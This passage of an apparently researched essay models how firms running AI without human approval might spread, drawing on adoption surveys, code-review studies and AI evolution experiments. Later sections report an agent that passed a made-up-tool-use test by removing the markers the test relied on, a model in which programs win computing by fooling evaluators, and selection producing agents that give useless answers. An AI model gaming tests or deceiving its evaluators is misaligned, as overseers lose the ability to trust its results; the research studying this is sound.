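The growth-only times are more likely to be too short than too long, because they assume a response of 0.8, the top of the range that the evidence supports. They also rely on data from manufacturers. In the study by Bottazzi and colleagues, the industry closest to office work is publishing, where the yearly growth response was only 0.17 in Italy and 0.04 in France. At 0.17, a practice with a 10-point advantage would take 270 years to spread.

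Those times also assume that the advantage never fades. If users' 10-point growth advantage shrank by a tenth every year, growth alone would raise the practice's share of the market from 1% to at most 2.2%.

With copying, a practice takes six to nine years to reach half the market, whatever the margin. At a 10-point advantage, copying accounts for 86% of the rise, and even a practice that reduced its users' growth by 5 points a year would reach half the market in about ten years. A rapid spread of autonomous operation would therefore be poor evidence that it is profitable.

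### The limit set by the spread of growth rates

Fisher's principle gives a check that doesn't require an estimate of margins. Dosi and colleagues found standard deviations of yearly growth of 20 points in France and 40 in the UK. With that much variation, growth alone can raise a practice's market share by at most 2 to 4 percentage points a year when its share is 1%, and by at most 10 to 20 points when its share is 50%. The 30-point case adds 0.24 points at 1% and 6 points at 50%, both within these limits.

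However, the lasting part of the French spread is only about 8 points. Once autonomous operation had about 13% of the market, the 30-point case would by itself require more lasting variation than that. Its 19-year estimate could therefore hold only in a market where firms' growth rates differ more than they do in French manufacturing.

AI could widen the differences in growth rates between firms. A firm that needs no human approvers can rent more computing and serve more customers within days, without first hiring and training approvers. Firms also differ in how much they spend on AI. According to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), which uses spending data from a payments company, the top 1% of businesses spend a median of $10,200 per employee per month on AI, while the median business spends $16.32. If spending on that scale affects growth at all, growth rates will differ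 more.

But the extra spread in growth might have little to do with autonomy. Ramp describes the top 1% as largely technology, finance and technical-services companies backed by venture capital, and such firms can grow quickly on investors' money. A forecaster who expects autonomous operation to become common mainly because the firms using it grow faster should check each year whether the standard deviation of growth is rising and whether the same firms stay ahead.

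### How fast firms take up AI

An imitation rate of 0.5 is within the range of roughly 0.3 to 0.6 that Mansfield's data imply for major industrial innovations. The nearest current evidence is a U.S. Census Bureau survey that asks employers every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* tabulates the answers. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, so the odds of use grew at a rate of about 0.50 a year.

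Like Mansfield's rates, this rate is based on counts of firms, so it reflects nearly all copying, along with some effect from new firms. Averaging six surveys at a time removes most of the noise and shows that the odds rose faster as the year went on.

| Twelve weeks ending | Firms using AI | Yearly growth rate of the odds since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 25 January 2026 | 17.9% | – |
| 19 April 2026 | 18.9% | 0.30 |
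| 12 July 2026 | 20.8% | 0.51 |
| 4 October 2026 | 23.3% | 0.64 |

If s and q were constant, the combined equation would give the same number in every row of the last column. The numbers differ, so either something changed during the year, such as models getting better or cheaper, or different kinds of firms adopt at different speeds. The data support the second explanation at least in part. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) charts the same survey by firm size. AI use at firms with 250 or more employees rose from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October, a rate of about 0.7 a year, while use at firms with one to four employees was 23.3% in October.

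Counting firms therefore understates how much business activity already involves AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32% did when the researchers weighted each firm by its employment. At a rate of 0.5 a year, growing from 18% to 32% would take about a year and a half.

Two changes to the survey's wording complicate the series. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", so earlier figures can't be combined with these. On 19 October 2026, following an executive order, it replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first survey with the new wording, the share answering yes fell from 24.6% to 24.2%, while the share answering "do not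 know" rose from 9.6% to 13.9%. Among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27.2% to 28.1%. In the two weeks to 1 November, 25.0% of all respondents answered yes.

Firms' own plans are a reasonable guide to AI use a few months ahead. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between December 2025 and May 2026, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months was 20% to 23%. TechInformed, describing a working paper from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis, reports that over 20% of firms expected in late 2025 to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it by the second quarter of 2026. In 2023, firms had expected growth of more than a quarter, but the actual figure was 14%. The reasons early adopters gave for using AI didn't consistently match what later happened in their industries,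 as we would expect if many of them were copying others without knowing the payoff.

AI agents are closer to autonomous operation than AI in general, and their spread looks different. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people at companies around the world, 40% of respondents from organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before. The log odds therefore rose by about 0.6 in a year. At smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22%, a rate close to zero. Dosi and colleagues, by contrast, found stronger selection among small and medium-sized firms than among large ones. Autonomous operation may therefore spread more by copying among large firms, and more by the faster growth of firms that use it among small ones.

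### Where firms have already dropped approval

Software companies keep the best records of human approval disappearing, because their systems log who checked each change. A developer proposes a change in a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it goes into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company met the goal in the tenth month. By then the number of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times.

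The company closed the gap mostly with AI reviewers. The share of pull requests with automated review rose from about 19% to about 84%, while the share reviewed by any person fell from 89% to 68%. The share without human review therefore rose from 11% to 32%. If that change took the full 28 months of the study, the odds that a pull request had no human review grew at about 0.6 a year. If it took only the ten months after the announcement, they grew at about 1.6 a year. Either way, this one company's rate was at least as high as the assumed q of 0.5.

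Throughout the period, about half of all pull requests had a human approval with no comment, while the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39% to 21%. At the start, 11% of pull requests were unapproved if we count approvals without comments, and 61% were unapproved if we count only reviews with a comment. A forecaster has to choose between these definitions before asking any firm about its practice.

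He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. Reverts, in which developers undo a change, became slightly less common as a share of pull requests. But they warn that such measures miss defects and outages, and they did not record profits or sales. They also regard the company as a near-best case, since it paid for unlimited use of the tools.

Other evidence from software is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI projects from 224 organisations. From 2024 to the end of the study, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI. Weighting by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for it. Among people who run many AI agents at once, the review rate fell from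 about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

Developers seem to drop human approval mainly because they can't keep up. In the survey in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), between 39% and 46% of developers had AI write review comments that a person then handled, and between 13% and 23% let AI do it autonomously. Interviews suggested that the growing number of pull requests pushes teams towards AI review. Checking AI's work may also take longer. He et al. found that AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging, with no extra rounds of review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-written code.

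Rates estimated from software are probably too high for most other activities. A developer can undo a bad change in minutes, but an insurer may never recover a wrong payment. Software customers rarely know whether anyone reviewed a program's code, whereas insurance customers might care a good deal whether a person read their claim.

### Profit and growth at firms that use AI

The measured effects of AI on profit are far smaller than the 5 to 30 points in the illustration. Tinkoff and colleagues found that 37% of respondents credited AI with any rise in their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before, even though the share scaling AI across the organisation rose from 38% to 44%. Only 6% were "high performers", who credited AI with at least 5% of operating profit and described its effect as significant.

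Suppose such a firm has an operating margin of 10%. A twentieth of that is half a point, which adds 0.4 points of growth a year at a growth response of 0.8. Selection would then take more than 1,100 years to raise the practice from 1% to 50%. AI would be worth 5 points of margin to this firm only if half of its operating profit came from AI.

Executives report similarly small effects. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of their firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on employment or productivity over the past three years. On average, they expected AI to raise their firm's output by 0.8% over the next three years, or less than 0.3 percentage points a year. Even if all of that gain came at the expense of rivals without AI, s would be about 0.003.

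These figures describe AI use, and removing human approval could be more profitable. At He and colleagues' company, AI sped up coding until human review became the bottleneck. Review may be holding back most of AI's benefit at other firms too. In the McKinsey figures, high performers were more than three times as likely as others to be scaling agents in most business functions, but they were also more likely to have decided when a person must check the output. Both findings make sense if the most successful users drop approval where mistakes do little harm and keep it elsewhere. However, there were only 92 high performers, and they judged AI's contribution to profit themselves.

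Trials of businesses run by AI give more direct but much narrower evidence. In the best-known one, Anthropic's Project Vend, a version of the company's Claude model ran a small shop in its office for about a month in 2025. The shop lost money, partly because the model sold some goods below cost and customers easily talked it into discounts. Newer models did better in a later phase. We can learn from one shop which mistakes such a system makes, but we can't estimate s from it.

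A trial to measure s would have to be large. If the standard deviation of firms' yearly growth is 20 points, 50 firms without approval and 50 with it are just enough to detect a difference of 8 points in one year. If it is 40 points, each group needs 200 firms to detect the same difference. Margins vary less than growth from year to year, so a trial that recorded profits could be smaller, but the forecaster would then have to trust an estimate of how growth responds to profit.

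### Costs, entrants, law and accidents

A firm that removes approval still pays for its AI system, and the margin advantage must be net of that cost. Ramp reports spending of $10,200 a month per employee for the top 1%, or about $122,000 a year. A fifth of McKinsey's respondents said that operating costs limited their use of AI. Prices are falling quickly, however. The price per million tokens (the units of text for which AI companies charge) fell 21% in the month before Ramp's November report, so a practice that is unprofitable this year may be profitable next year. In that case, s rises over time.

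New firms can start without approvers and so avoid the cost of reorganising. Suppose firms without approvers have a 10-point margin advantage, and new ones take 1% of the other firms' sales each year. The practice then spreads from 1% to 50% of sales in 25 years, compared with 57 years without entry. If firms also copy the practice at a rate of 0.5 a year, entry shortens the time only from 7.9 years to 6.1. Entrants matter most if established firms are slow to change.

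The law can limit the final share as well as the speed. If it required a person to approve claims that make up 60% of the market, the practice would stop at 40% however profitable it was. Legal uncertainty would lower q, because firms would wait to see what courts and regulators do. Halving q to 0.25 lengthens the base case from 7.9 years to 13.9. Liability would slow the spread by reducing profit. If insurance against their systems' mistakes costs users 2% of sales, a 10-point margin advantage falls to 8 points, which adds 14 years to the growth-only time but about three months when firms copy.

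Rare large losses are harder to include because they seldom appear in the data. If each firm without approval has a 2% chance every year of an error that closes it, s falls from 0.08 to 0.06 in the 10-point case, and growth alone takes 77 years instead of 57. A forecaster who watched 25 of these firms for a year would have a 60% chance of seeing no closure, and would then overestimate s. If many firms rely on the same AI model, a single fault could hit all of them at once, so the losses wouldn't average out across firms. A public accident could also deter firms that were about to copy the practice. If it stopped all copying for three years, the base case would take 10.5 years.

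### Which assumption matters most

The next table starts from the case with a 10-point margin advantage, a growth response of 0.8, a q of 0.5 and a starting share of 1%. In that case, autonomous operation reaches half the market in 7.9 years. Each row changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Slower case | Years | Faster case | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation rate | 0.1 | 25.5 | 1.0 | 4.3 |
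| Starting share | 0.1% | 11.9 | 5% | 5.1 |
| Extra margin | 5 points | 8.5 | 30 points | 6.2 |
| Growth response | 0.1 | 9.0 | 0.8 (as before) | 7.9 |
| Entrants' yearly gain | None (as before) | 7.9 | 1% of others' sales | 6.1 |

The forecast is most sensitive to the imitation rate, which has the least direct evidence. The rate for general AI use rose from 0.30 to 0.64 within a year, McKinsey's figures for agents give about 0.6 at large organisations and zero at smaller ones, and one software company's record gives 0.6 to 1.6 for unreviewed code. None of these measures how fast firms in, say, insurance stop requiring human approval. If those firms hardly copy each other, the margin advantage and the growth response determine the speed, and the predicted spread takes decades or centuries.

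The starting share depends largely on how autonomous operation is defined. If silent approvals counted as unapproved work, the share would already be above half in some activities.

The same survey, repeated a year later, could estimate both unknowns. Suppose a statistical agency asks 10,000 firms what fraction of an activity goes ahead without a person approving it, and 100 say all of it does. If q is 0.5, about 164 will say so a year later. Because of sampling error, the two surveys would only narrow q to between about 0.25 and 0.75, which means autonomous operation would reach half the market in 5.5 to 14 years. The Census Bureau sends its AI question to 200,000 businesses at a time, enough to narrow that range considerably if it also asked about approval.

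## Whether firms run by AI would evolve faster than firms run by people

The forecasts for autonomous AI operation use growth responses and copying rates from firms run by people. Software might change these figures, because a firm can copy a program exactly, try many versions cheaply and replace a bad one within minutes. How much difference this would make depends partly on why ordinary firms evolve so little.

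### Why good firms don't multiply

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that firms compete and fail but don't evolve in the strong sense of building complicated useful structures. Bankruptcy removes incompetent firms, so the firms we see are better than average. Similarly, we see more long-lived stars because they burn longer, but they don't pass their longevity on to new stars.

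The effects of selection accumulate only if descendants still resemble their ancestors after many generations. Much of a firm's character comes from its senior people, who can't work for both the parent and a spin-off. If a firm's great-great-grandchildren hardly resemble it, Yudkowsky reasons, no more than four generations of selection can add up. DNA copies itself with about one error per hundred million letters, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations it needs to spread, and another gene that depends on it can then arise.

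Gwern Branwen similarly argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that firms vary and markets eliminate some of them, but a firm can't replicate itself. A spin-off may have none of what made its parent good, and an acquired firm keeps its old habits. If firms could replicate, he says, the descendants of one excellent firm would by now have taken over industry after industry.

Suppose a chain opens each new branch with staff from the previous one and loses some of its advantage over rivals each time. The table shows how much is left.

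| Advantage kept in each copy | After 4 copies | After 20 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| 99% | 96% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.99% | Nearly 100% | 99.8% | 99% |

The time formula still holds, because a practice that already exists can spread as long as the firms that use it keep it while they grow. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post similarly argued that if a self-copying machine lost its off switch, its descendants could take over in a single step, without evolving anything complicated. By this argument, however, bankruptcies alone cannot assemble a better kind of firm from many small accidents. In Yudkowsky's account, people design the complicated parts, and the market adds only information about which designs went bankrupt.

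### What software changes

A firm that handles claims with software can run the same system in a new branch on the day it opens. Branwen's example is AlphaZero, a game-playing program whose copies all play as well as the original, and programmers can then improve it further. Copying a firm's software doesn't copy its customers, licences or reputation, so it reproduces only part of what makes the firm profitable.

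Easy copying could raise the growth response. The bakery in the earlier example needed £1 of equipment for each pound of yearly sales and reinvested half its profit, which gave a response of 0.5. A firm that mostly rents computing might need only 25p, so if it also reinvested half its profit, its response would be 2. With a 10-point margin advantage, selection would take a practice from 1% to 50% of the market in 23 years instead of 92. This assumes that the firm can find customers as fast as it can add capacity, which may well be the harder part.

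Exact copying can also slow selection down. Yudkowsky imagines tiny machines that copy encrypted instructions so precisely that no error can pass to the next generation. They would hardly evolve, because selection needs differences between them. Something similar would happen if every insurer rented the same claims system from one AI company. Suppose this cut the standard deviation of insurers' profit margins from 5 percentage points to 1. At a growth response of 0.4, selection would then raise the average margin by 0.004 points a year instead of 0.1.

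Firms could restore the variety by adapting the system, and AI makes this much easier. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes how OpenAI used about 10,000 AI agents to work on a famous problem about fluid flow. The agents tried different approaches, built on the promising ones and reached a proposed solution in about 88 hours. No firm run by people could try 10,000 ways of handling a claim. But all this variety is inside one organisation, which decides what to keep. In the nested Price equation, the resulting change would appear as selection within firms, or as learning, without any customer moving to a rival.

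Branwen points out that bankruptcy gives a firm little to learn from, since the firm makes millions or billions of decisions and gets a single piece of feedback, whether it went bankrupt. Software can get feedback on every task. He describes many systems as having two levels, a fast inner process that learns but may aim at the wrong thing and a slow outer process, such as bankruptcy, that selects by actual results. AI speeds up the inner process enormously, but turnover among firms still depends on how quickly customers leave and the money runs out.

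### Natural selection or breeding

Some researchers worry more about where AI evolution leads than about how fast it happens. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that AI systems will eventually meet the conditions for natural selection, and he expected selfish behaviour to result (cited in Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*).

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich questioned in 2025 how much natural selection can explain about advanced AI. People choose which systems to run, copy and delete, so the process looks more like cattle breeding than evolution in the wild. Boudry went further in 2026 and called today's AI domesticated rather than feral. Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry, who had warned of a new major transition in evolution in an earlier article, replied that the threat was too grave to leave to intuition.

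The Price equation applies to breeding and natural selection alike, because it describes only how traits are associated with being copied. A breeder can select for any trait she can see, including harmlessness, while a market selects for whatever keeps people paying for a system. In a firm under pressure, breeding and market selection may not differ much. A manager who keeps the cheapest fifth of her AI agents is breeding them for low cost, and she will also get whatever other traits tend to come with it.

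### Twenty agents in a simulated market

In an experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues, each run had 20 agents, all using Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents differed only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model reads before each task. In each of 25 rounds, every agent got the same problem, which involved multiplying and subtracting five-digit numbers.

Agents started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer cost 500, while in the other, wrong answers cost nothing but each output token cost 1. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the market. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random and had the same language model rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation". The agents had no information about the payment rules, no feedback and no memory, so none of them could plan or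 adjust.

A third, neutral condition had no money. Two random agents left each round, and rewritten copies of other randomly chosen agents replaced them. The table gives averages over ten runs of each condition.

| | Round 1 | Errors fined | Tokens charged | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 37–38% | 94% | 10% | 67% |
| Tokens per answer | 309–312 | 443 | 160 | 383 |
| Agents replaced each round | – | 0.74 | 1.99 | 2 |
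| Founding agents with descendants | 20 | 5.1 | 1.3 | 6.7 |

The last three columns describe the final round, except in the row for replacements, which gives averages over the whole run.

When tokens cost money, agents came to use few tokens and almost always gave wrong answers, although the market did not reward wrong answers. The model does arithmetic by writing out the steps, so agents that write less get fewer answers right. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across all 1,751 agents, and selection for lower token use also reduced accuracy. One surviving prompt included the line "You are a silent calculator", while surviving prompts in the other market had instructions to work step by step and double-check.

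When errors carried fines, accuracy rose from 37% to 94% with less than one complete change of population. Only about 19 replacement agents per run lasted long enough to answer a question. An agent in that market had to be right 80% of the time to break even, and it went bankrupt if its first three answers were wrong. When tokens cost money, selection was still under way at the end, when the average agent used 160 tokens to earn 100 units and so lost 60 units a round.

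Accuracy rose by 29 points even in the neutral condition, which had no selection, probably because a model asked to rewrite a prompt tends to add instructions to be careful. In the Price equation, this is a learning effect. The rise wasn't statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but Pilgrim and colleagues don't rule out such a bias. They attribute three of the four changes to selection, leaving out the rise in token use when errors carried fines because it wasn't reliably larger than in the neutral condition. Subtracting the neutral rise in accuracy from the rise under selection would probably understate the effect of selection, because the neutral runs had about two and a half times as many replacements, and so more rewriting. The collapse in accuracy is better evidence of selection than the gain, because selection had to overcome any bias toward accuracy.

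Pilgrim and colleagues tested one model on one kind of task, and tuned the population size, the number of rounds and the rewriting instruction in a pilot. Their agents never traded or set prices. The researchers also chose the rule that the five most profitable agents supply the replacements, so the experiment is in some ways closer to selective breeding than to an open market.

A breeder who wanted correct answers could have charged for errors as well as tokens. An agent like those at the end of the first market uses 283 more tokens per answer than one from the second, but is right 84 percentage points more often. At one unit per token, it would be more profitable if the charge per error were above about 340 units. Nobody tested this, and it would work only where the buyer can tell a wrong answer from a right one. Pilgrim and colleagues note that in many fields checking is impossible or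 people don't bother.

### AI systems that design their successors

In that experiment, researchers arranged the rewriting. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) asks what happens when AI systems write their own successors while people decide how much computing each successor gets. A program's fitness is the amount of computing it gets.

Harris starts from the Price equation and Fisher's theorem. If programs only copied themselves, average fitness could never fall. In biology, mutation changes this a little through small random steps, most of them harmful. A program that designs its successor may produce something entirely unlike itself, so the learning term can be large, and either positive or negative. If two equally common programs have growth factors of 1.1 and 1.3, selection alone raises the average from 1.2 to 1.208. If each program also designs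 a successor whose growth factor is 0.05 lower than its own, the average falls by 0.04 instead.

Average fitness therefore need not rise, and could even fall towards zero. A program's long-run success depends on how well its descendants do. Harris measures this by the average growth factor of the program's line over many generations, using a geometric mean because growth multiplies. Suppose one program grows by a factor of 1.5 but its successors don't grow, while another program and its successors all grow by a factor of 1.2 each generation. After ten generations, the first line is 1.5 times its original size and the second is 6.2 times.

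Harris then finds conditions under which average fitness must climb to the highest level that any reachable design can attain. Fitness needs an upper limit, and every program must have at least some fixed chance of leaving a locked copy, which only ever reproduces itself. Suppose the chance is 10% and the best possible growth factor is 2. Programs that keep redesigning themselves lose a tenth of their offspring to locked copies each generation, so their numbers can grow by a factor of at most 1.8. A locked copy with a factor of 1.9 outgrows them, and each better design leaves locked copies of its own. A company could do something similar by keeping some of its business on earlier versions of its software, but a firm run by people has no copy of its earlier self to return to.

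The same conditions can preserve bad traits. If people decide which programs get computing, a program may gain both by being useful and by fooling its evaluators. Harris shows that when the two gains add up and the two traits evolve independently, both traits rise to their maximum. He suggests basing the decision on objective tests, though he concedes that programs might still exploit flaws in them. The experiment by Pilgrim and colleagues used an objective measure, the number of tokens, and still produced useless answers.

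For firms, the model's biggest omission may be that its lines of programs can't merge or borrow code from each other, which software companies often do. The programs also can't communicate or respond to what people do.

### Learning against selection

Lo and Zhao directly compare adaptation by selection with adaptation by learning. In their model, each member of a population chooses between two actions, and in each generation only one action lets those who chose it reproduce. A lineage grows fastest in the long run if the share of its members choosing each action equals that action's chance of success.

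In their worked example, the first action's chance of success rises permanently from 40% to 60%. One member in 10,000 belongs to a line that already chooses it 60% of the time, and the rest still choose it 40% of the time. Under what they call Darwinian evolution, nobody changes, so the better line has to outgrow the rest. Under Lamarckian evolution, named after the biologist who thought animals pass on what they acquire in life, the others also close a tenth of the gap each generation and hand the improvement down. In the third case, each line also tries random variants, keeps the best and learns from there. The table shows how many generations it takes for the lost growth to fall to a given fraction.

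| Way of adapting | 10% left | 1% left | 0.1% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection alone | 125 | 145 | 160 |
| Selection and learning | 11 | 22 | 33 |
| With one variant per generation | 3.4 | 6.2 | 9.0 |
| With ten variants per generation | 2.0 | 3.9 | 5.2 |

The time formula gives nearly the same figure for selection alone. The better line outgrows the others by 0.081 a generation, so it needs about 141 generations to go from 0.01% to 90% of the population, when about 1% of the loss remains. Learning avoids the slow start because the majority improves without being replaced. Each extra variant helps less than the last, and a population with ten times as many variants still needs more than half as many generations.

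Learning is faster than selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8% of the gap each generation. At 5%, selection would eventually be faster, but learning would still reach the 1% mark in about 45 generations because it doesn't depend on a rare line. The model also assumes that learning and variants always move behaviour in the right direction.

In a second version, Lo and Zhao drop that assumption and give the evaluator the wrong target. The population then approaches the wrong behaviour as quickly as it would have approached the right one, and having more variants gets it there sooner. In their example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system whose agents rewrite their own code, one agent got a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers the test relied on.

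Selection eventually corrects the error, because the line with the right behaviour still grows faster, but a small error gives that line only a small advantage. If the evaluator aims at 55% instead of 60%, the better line outgrows the others by about 0.005 a generation and takes about 1,800 generations to grow from one member in 10,000 to half the population.

In a firm run by AI, the two processes would also run at different speeds. Software that closed a tenth of the gap every day would be nine tenths of the way to the wrong target after 22 days. A market that sorted firms by their yearly growth would take about 1,800 years to undo that change, unless someone noticed the mistake and changed the target.
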